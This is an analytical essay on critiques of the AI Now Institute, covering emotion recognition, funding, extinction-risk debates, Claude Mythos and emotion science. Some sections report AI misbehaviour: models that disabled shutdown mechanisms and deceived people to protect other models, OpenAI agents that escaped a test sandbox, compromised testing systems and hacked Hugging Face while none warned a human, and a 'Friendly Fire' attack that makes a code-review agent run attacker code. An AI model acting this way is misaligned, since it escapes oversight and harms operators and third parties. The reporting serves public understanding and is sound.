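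AI Now's position does not depend on the software being inaccurate. Whittaker had told Congress that even accurate face recognition would harm people with less power. Better test scores do not weaken that argument, and greater accuracy makes a system more useful for tracking people. But AI Now has also cited doubts about accuracy when they helped its case, as in its letter for the Brooklyn tenants. As the software improves, AI Now has to rely more on its argument about power and explain why safeguards such as a supervisor's approval or a limit to serious crimes would not be enough.

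AI Now's 2019 report used HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, as an example of the emotion recognition it wanted to ban. The report argued that such software tends to favour privileged groups. A HireVue spokeswoman responded that many candidates had benefited because the technology helped "remove the very significant human bias" in hiring, according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*.

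HireVue is right that the fair comparison is with human interviewers, who are often prejudiced. A flawed system could still treat candidates better than they do, but the company would have to demonstrate this, and its spokeswoman gave no figures. AI Now's more basic objection was that research had found multiple flaws in the methods for reading moods from facial expressions. If the software cannot measure what it is supposed to measure, replacing a biased interviewer with it does not make hiring fair. Under a ban on emotion recognition, employers could still reduce bias in other ways, such as by asking every candidate the same questions.

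### The cost to innovation

Bans prevent useful applications of a technology as well as harmful ones. The FTC argued similarly in December 2025, when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that people could use to write false product reviews. The agency said it was wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* describes this as the FTC's first step under a White House plan that told it to review all its past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation. AI Now would reply that if regulators wait for proof of harm, the people affected must first suffer it and then find the evidence themselves.

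Ferguson made the argument about cost at a Senate hearing in April 2026. He said the FTC's preliminary analysis of a Biden-era proposal on AI and algorithmic pricing had found "staggering" compliance costs, and he called the EU AI Act a "recipe for killing innovation", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. He was not discussing AI Now, and an estimate of costs cannot show that a rule is bad without a comparison to the harm the rule would prevent.

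In his 2024 letter, Cruz also objects that burdensome reporting requirements protect established AI companies from new competitors. AI Now partly agrees, and has made a related complaint about audits. But Cruz concludes that government should regulate less, while AI Now wants it to replace such procedures with firm limits.

A firm limit is simpler to obey, since a company only has to avoid the banned use, but it can destroy a start-up whose only product depends on that use. In 2019, market analysts expected sales in "affective computing", the wider field that includes emotion recognition, to grow from $22.2 billion to $90 billion by 2024. The forecast explains why companies resist a ban, but it does not measure what the public would lose. None of these critics estimates that loss for the bans AI Now supports, so the objection is hard to weigh.

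### Who pays for AI Now

Fox News reported in 2023 that AI Now's website listed four donors: George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's Omidyar Network, and Luminate, which Omidyar established with his wife Pam. It did not report how much any of them gave. The Soros, Omidyar and Ford networks have also funded More Perfect Union, AI Now's partner in the People's AI Assembly, and the Open Markets Institute, where Khan was once director of legal policy. Critics see this as a group of wealthy progressive donors placing its people in a federal agency.

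AI Now responds in its funding statement that its money generally supports its broad goals rather than particular projects, and that it does not let funders dictate its research or influence its findings. This assurance answers only part of the criticism, because foundations don't need to dictate anything if they choose groups that already agree with them. But shared donors are not evidence that those donors directed anyone's work at the FTC.

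The institute's early funding is less clear. AI Now says that it does not "currently" take money from corporate donors, and its promise of independence covers "past or present" funders and affiliated institutions, including corporate ones. Technology companies may therefore once have supported it, but AI Now gives no names or sums in the statement. Its founders did have ties to the industry. Crawford held a post at Microsoft, and Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research Group.

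Refusing corporate money makes it harder to accuse AI Now of going easy on the companies it studies. It also leaves the institute dependent on foundations, and outsiders cannot tell how much it relies on any one of them without knowing the size of each grant.

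## The case from AI safety researchers and other scholars: framing, evidence and methods

Industry groups think campaigners exaggerate the dangers of AI, whereas many AI safety researchers think groups like AI Now play down the worst of them. These researchers object mainly to the claim that existential risk (the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) is a distraction. Scholars in other fields object to AI Now's early ties to technology companies, an essay it published and the science behind its position on emotion recognition.

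### AI Now's view of extinction warnings

AI Now's oldest objection is that a focus on future AI draws attention away from the harms of existing systems. In the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI's chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety*, Myers West says that concentrating on how to control future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon", when existing ones already reinforce biases and may leak private information. She also thinks this focus suits companies. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, she points out that OpenAI asks for regulation of models above some threshold or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work. Such rules would not cover any product already on sale.

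The AI Now Institute argued in *Artificial Power* that talk of AGI makes one future look imminent and inevitable, which helps the companies that claim to be building it. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which AI Now reposted, describes how this might happen. In its account, fear of an all-powerful machine makes governments race to get it first, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

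Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, wants AI companies to meet the risk assessment standards that other dangerous industries already follow. She used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI and has a background in nuclear safety. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told CNN in September 2026. She called extinction threats "fear-mongering" and said she was much more worried about unreliable AI in settings where errors kill people, such as military targeting.

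Sceptics outside AI Now hold similar views. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks but thinks constant attention to the end of the world has made things worse. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and little in between.

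### The reply from AI safety researchers

The basic argument for taking loss of control seriously starts with companies trying to build AI that outperforms people and acts on its own. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue what people want, and a capable enough system that pursued something else might stop people from correcting it. To refute this argument, AI Now would have to show that one of these steps is wrong or very unlikely. It mostly argues about who gains from the fear, but people can profit from warnings about a real danger.

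Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability comes closer to a refutation, but no one could meet it for an event that has never happened. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, argues that researchers can still analyse such a risk if they study how it might come about, test the components and state which observations would change their minds. Some components can already be tested. For example, researchers at two University of California campuses reported that seven leading models had disabled shutdown mechanisms and deceived people to protect other models, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Such a result is relevant to whether people could correct a system, but it is little evidence about extinction, which would need many further steps.

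Davila Montenegro agrees with Khlaaf about deadlines and sees no defensible basis for telling the public that extinction within four years is established science. AI researchers as a group also seem closer to AI Now than the headlines suggest. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that their answers differed greatly from public warnings about extinction. But the survey does not show that researchers dismiss the risk, because people can name misinformation as their main worry and still think there is a serious chance of catastrophe.

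### Criticism of the left

Much of the criticism that people apply to AI Now is about a wider group. In *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, 2026), Dan Kagan-Kans argued that left-wing intellectuals dismiss AI as a machine for guessing the next word and have left the debate about its future to the right. His main examples are the linguist Emily Bender, the writer Cory Doctorow and four magazines. He compares them to conservatives who thought carbon dioxide was too small a part of the atmosphere to matter, and says both groups mistake a description of a mechanism for proof that its effects are small. Training a model to predict the next word across a vast range of text may force it to represent a good deal about the world, even though the task sounds trivial.

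Only part of this applies to AI Now. Kagan-Kans says people who think AI is fake see no need to do anything about it. AI Now, however, wants strict regulation and says its case holds whether or not the technology works. But *Artificial Power* does belittle what AI can do. It called hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, an "intractable" problem, and said in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon". In response to similar claims, Kagan-Kans says the leading labs' revenues have been growing five- to tenfold a year. Revenue is not profit, but growth that fast makes it hard to claim that no profitable uses are in sight.

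The journalist Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, and called Transformer an "effective altruist" newsletter, after a movement in which many people prioritize existential risk. Merchant, in turn, describes himself as a reporter in residence at AI Now, so he is not an independent source on whether the institute's side is winning, though that doesn't make him wrong.

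Catherine Bracy, who leads the progressive group TechEquity, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans in *The Critics are Right*, though Merchant persuaded her that the left was doing better than its critics thought. She cited a coalition of more than 40 groups making progress on AI rules in California. But she thinks the left talks too much about structures and governance, and cannot offer people a vision of life with AI if it has already conceded that the technology is unimportant. Her criticism of abstract talk about corporate power applies fairly well to AI Now, though its recent campaigns on data centres and electricity bills are more concrete.

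### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

If the distraction argument is right, present harms should get less attention when existential risk gets more. The spring of 2023 was a good test because several prominent warnings about extinction followed the release of GPT-4 in March. Late that year, an AI governance analyst who admitted to being closer to the safety camp compared policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants from before and after the warnings. The analyst also drew a looser comparison with environmentalism.

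Policymakers still seemed interested in present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, whose research had helped the campaign against face recognition, called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers. The organisers had said that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with present harms.

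For the search data, the analyst used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. The table shows the estimated change in searches for a topic when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary.

| Search topic | Estimated change (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
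|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 |
| Meredith Whittaker | 0.1 | −0.06 to 0.35 |
| Algorithmic bias | 0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |

Copyright and AI ethics may have lost some attention, but AI Now apparently did not. Advocates who focused on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Funders continued to support work on present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and $1.1 million to another group in the field.

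This is weak evidence, as the analyst acknowledged. The model assumes that no outside event affected both kinds of search at once, and grants made in August may reflect decisions from before the spring. A few months is also too short to see whether legislators' priorities changed. Still, people who say that extinction talk crowds out other concerns have rarely offered any data.

In September 2026 extinction was in the news again after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The AI Now Institute lists nine articles on AI safety from 15 to 22 September that its staff wrote or were quoted in. Kak told the Guardian that the news had opened "a policy window". This is hard to reconcile with the simple argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. But reporters were asking AI Now about extinction, and answering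 them took time that its staff could have spent on hiring software or policing.

Concerns about existential risk may be at a disadvantage in the campaign against data centres. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium in spring 2026, Sanders talked about extinction at length and Ocasio-Cortez did not. Transformer concluded that safety concerns were a "very junior partner" in the coalition, behind labour and environmental groups with more members and lobbyists.

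### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a clear test of Khlaaf's doubts about what AI can do. Anthropic said the model was too good at hacking for general release. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told NBC News that Anthropic's post left out many details that outsiders needed to check its claims. The institute also collected more specific complaints she made to British newspapers that month. She said Anthropic had given no false-positive rate (how often the model reported flaws that weren't real) and no comparison with existing security tools, and had prevented independent experts from testing the model by restricting it. She later called the announcement "a marketing post".

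In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport similarly thought early independent tests suggested that Mythos might be little more than an older Anthropic model tuned for a few benchmarks.

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Khlaaf's questions were therefore reasonable, and those about finding flaws were still partly open two months later. But what the announcement said about exploiting flaws was much more than marketing.

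Anthropic later supplied some of the missing numbers through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos to secure their software. According to figures listed by Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of the company, Mythos reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those, and nearly 1,600, or 90.6%, were real. This answers Khlaaf's question about false positives for the findings that people checked, but not for the other 21,000, and it doesn't show how many flaws an older tool would have found.

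Safety researchers also care about what such skills mean for control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's own estimate that the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". AI Now would object that Anthropic is assessing its own model, but a company that only wanted to advertise its safety would have little reason to report a higher risk.

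### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had broken out of a controlled test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Whitehead, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Escaped a Controlled Test*). Two days later, Khlaaf told NBC News that she was sceptical about how serious the hack was, because neither company had said enough about its security. She blamed "a task with poor parameters" rather than AI acting without human control. She also told TIME that sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test software, are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly closed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. The AI Now Institute lists both interviews.

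The incident was worse than first reported. In August, OpenAI revealed that its agents had compromised the company's own testing systems weeks before they reached Hugging Face, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Reveals AI Agents Turned on Its Own Testing Environment* (2026). Researchers then found warning signs from two months before the hack, and OpenAI conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026).

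The evaluation group METR studied records of 1,206 agents. About 700 showed evidence of taking part in the attack, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer. At least 20 questioned in their written reasoning whether to join in the attack or other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no sign that any agent tried to.

Khlaaf's early doubts about the seriousness of the hack now look mistaken, but her explanation of how it happened still looks sound. She said in September that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data, and the missed warnings support her. She is less convincing when she contrasts a badly specified task with a loss of control. AI safety researchers have long worried that a system will pursue a badly specified task by means nobody wanted, so they see bad specification as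 a common cause of losing control. Better security would have contained the agents, but the lack of it does not explain why hundreds of them joined an attack and none reported it.

The incident also weakens AI Now's argument from the unreliability of AI. In a March 2026 comment on military AI, Khlaaf wrote that generative models often have an accuracy of about 50%. That would be disastrous for choosing bombing targets, but it gives less reason to doubt that AI could be dangerous on its own, because a hacker with hundreds of agents can fail most of the time and still get in.

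### Where the two camps agree

Both camps distrust voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its responsible scaling policy, which Myers West described as a pledge to stop building models if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, cited the same change when it gathered signatures for a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

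Khlaaf and the safety researchers still disagree about what was wrong with the pledge. Khlaaf thinks it had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary errors and misuse, such as fraud carried out with Anthropic's chatbot. The safety researchers wanted the company to keep its promise about catastrophes. In Nature, Khlaaf compared AI with aviation and banking to argue for independent inspection with real penalties, which could address both concerns.

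AI Now's technical work overlaps with safety research too. In July 2026 it published an attack called "Friendly Fire", which showed that an AI agent asked to check open-source code for security holes could run an attacker's code on the user's machine. A safety researcher studying whether AI can reliably guard other AI would find that useful, whatever they think of AI Now's views on extinction.

### Consent and "Excavating AI"

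Other scholars have criticized AI Now's work without taking a position on extinction. One dispute concerns *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, issued under AI Now's name. It criticized the way people are categorized in the photo collections that researchers use to train and test image software. Crawford and Paglen also showed such images in *Training Humans*, an exhibition in Milan.

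Michael Lyons criticized Crawford and Paglen's "Excavating AI" in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). He had helped create one of the image collections they discussed, 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. Lyons said the women had agreed to scientific use of their faces, not to appearing in an art show. He argued that Crawford and Paglen contradicted themselves by showing the photographs while criticizing others for using people's images without consent. He also thought they had misdescribed the image collections.

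Crawford and Paglen's defenders could say that critics have to show what is in a collection, and that many of these images were already circulating widely. This argument is stronger for an essay, where a few examples are enough and faces can be blurred, than for an exhibition. It also resembles how a technology company might defend using photographs it found online. Lyons's objection doesn't refute the essay's main point about categories, and AI Now did not run the exhibition. But an institute that asks companies to respect consent should meet the same standard in the work it publishes.

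### Katz on corporate ties

Yarden Katz made a more political criticism in *Artificial Whiteness* (2020). He argued that "critical AI experts", including people at AI Now, help the field adapt to criticism when they should be asking whether it deserves to exist. He distrusted their closeness to the companies they criticized, and AI Now's founders did have posts at Microsoft and Google. Katz also thought demands for fairer software could end up improving the tools of policing and prisons, since face recognition that works equally well on everyone is still a means of surveillance.

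Katz's criticism fits AI Now's early support for audits better than its later positions. In her 2020 testimony, Whittaker opposed even accurate face recognition, which is close to Katz's own point, and the institute now refuses corporate money. Corporate ties may have made the early institute more cautious, but it still became much more hostile to the industry.

### The science of emotion recognition

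AI Now justified its proposed ban on emotion recognition partly by citing the technology's "contested scientific foundations". The main authority for this claim is a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people reliably make a certain face when they feel a certain emotion, whether they make that face only then, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. People do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But they often show anger in other ways, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

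Later work supports both halves of that finding. Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined earlier experiments in a 2021 analysis and found that the full expression predicted by theory accompanied an emotion only about 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The same year, Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to study 16 facial expressions in six million online videos from 144 countries. Certain expressions tended to appear in the same kinds of situation, and about 70% of those associations held across 12 regions of the world.

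The video study shows that facial expressions are not random and have much in common across cultures. But it linked faces to situations such as weddings or sports, using software trained on people's judgements of expressions, and did not measure what anyone in the videos felt. A pattern across millions of videos can also be too weak to show whether one job applicant is nervous, bored or dishonest.

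AI Now is therefore right that an employer or insurer should not infer a person's feelings from their face, although faces do carry some information about emotion. Weak evidence does not by itself require a ban, since a regulator could instead make each vendor prove that its product works before anyone uses it. The EU chose to ban emotion recognition at work and in schools, where people can seldom refuse it. In other settings, the choice depends partly on how far one trusts vendors to test their own products, and AI Now's long-standing criticism of audits explains why it prefers a ban.
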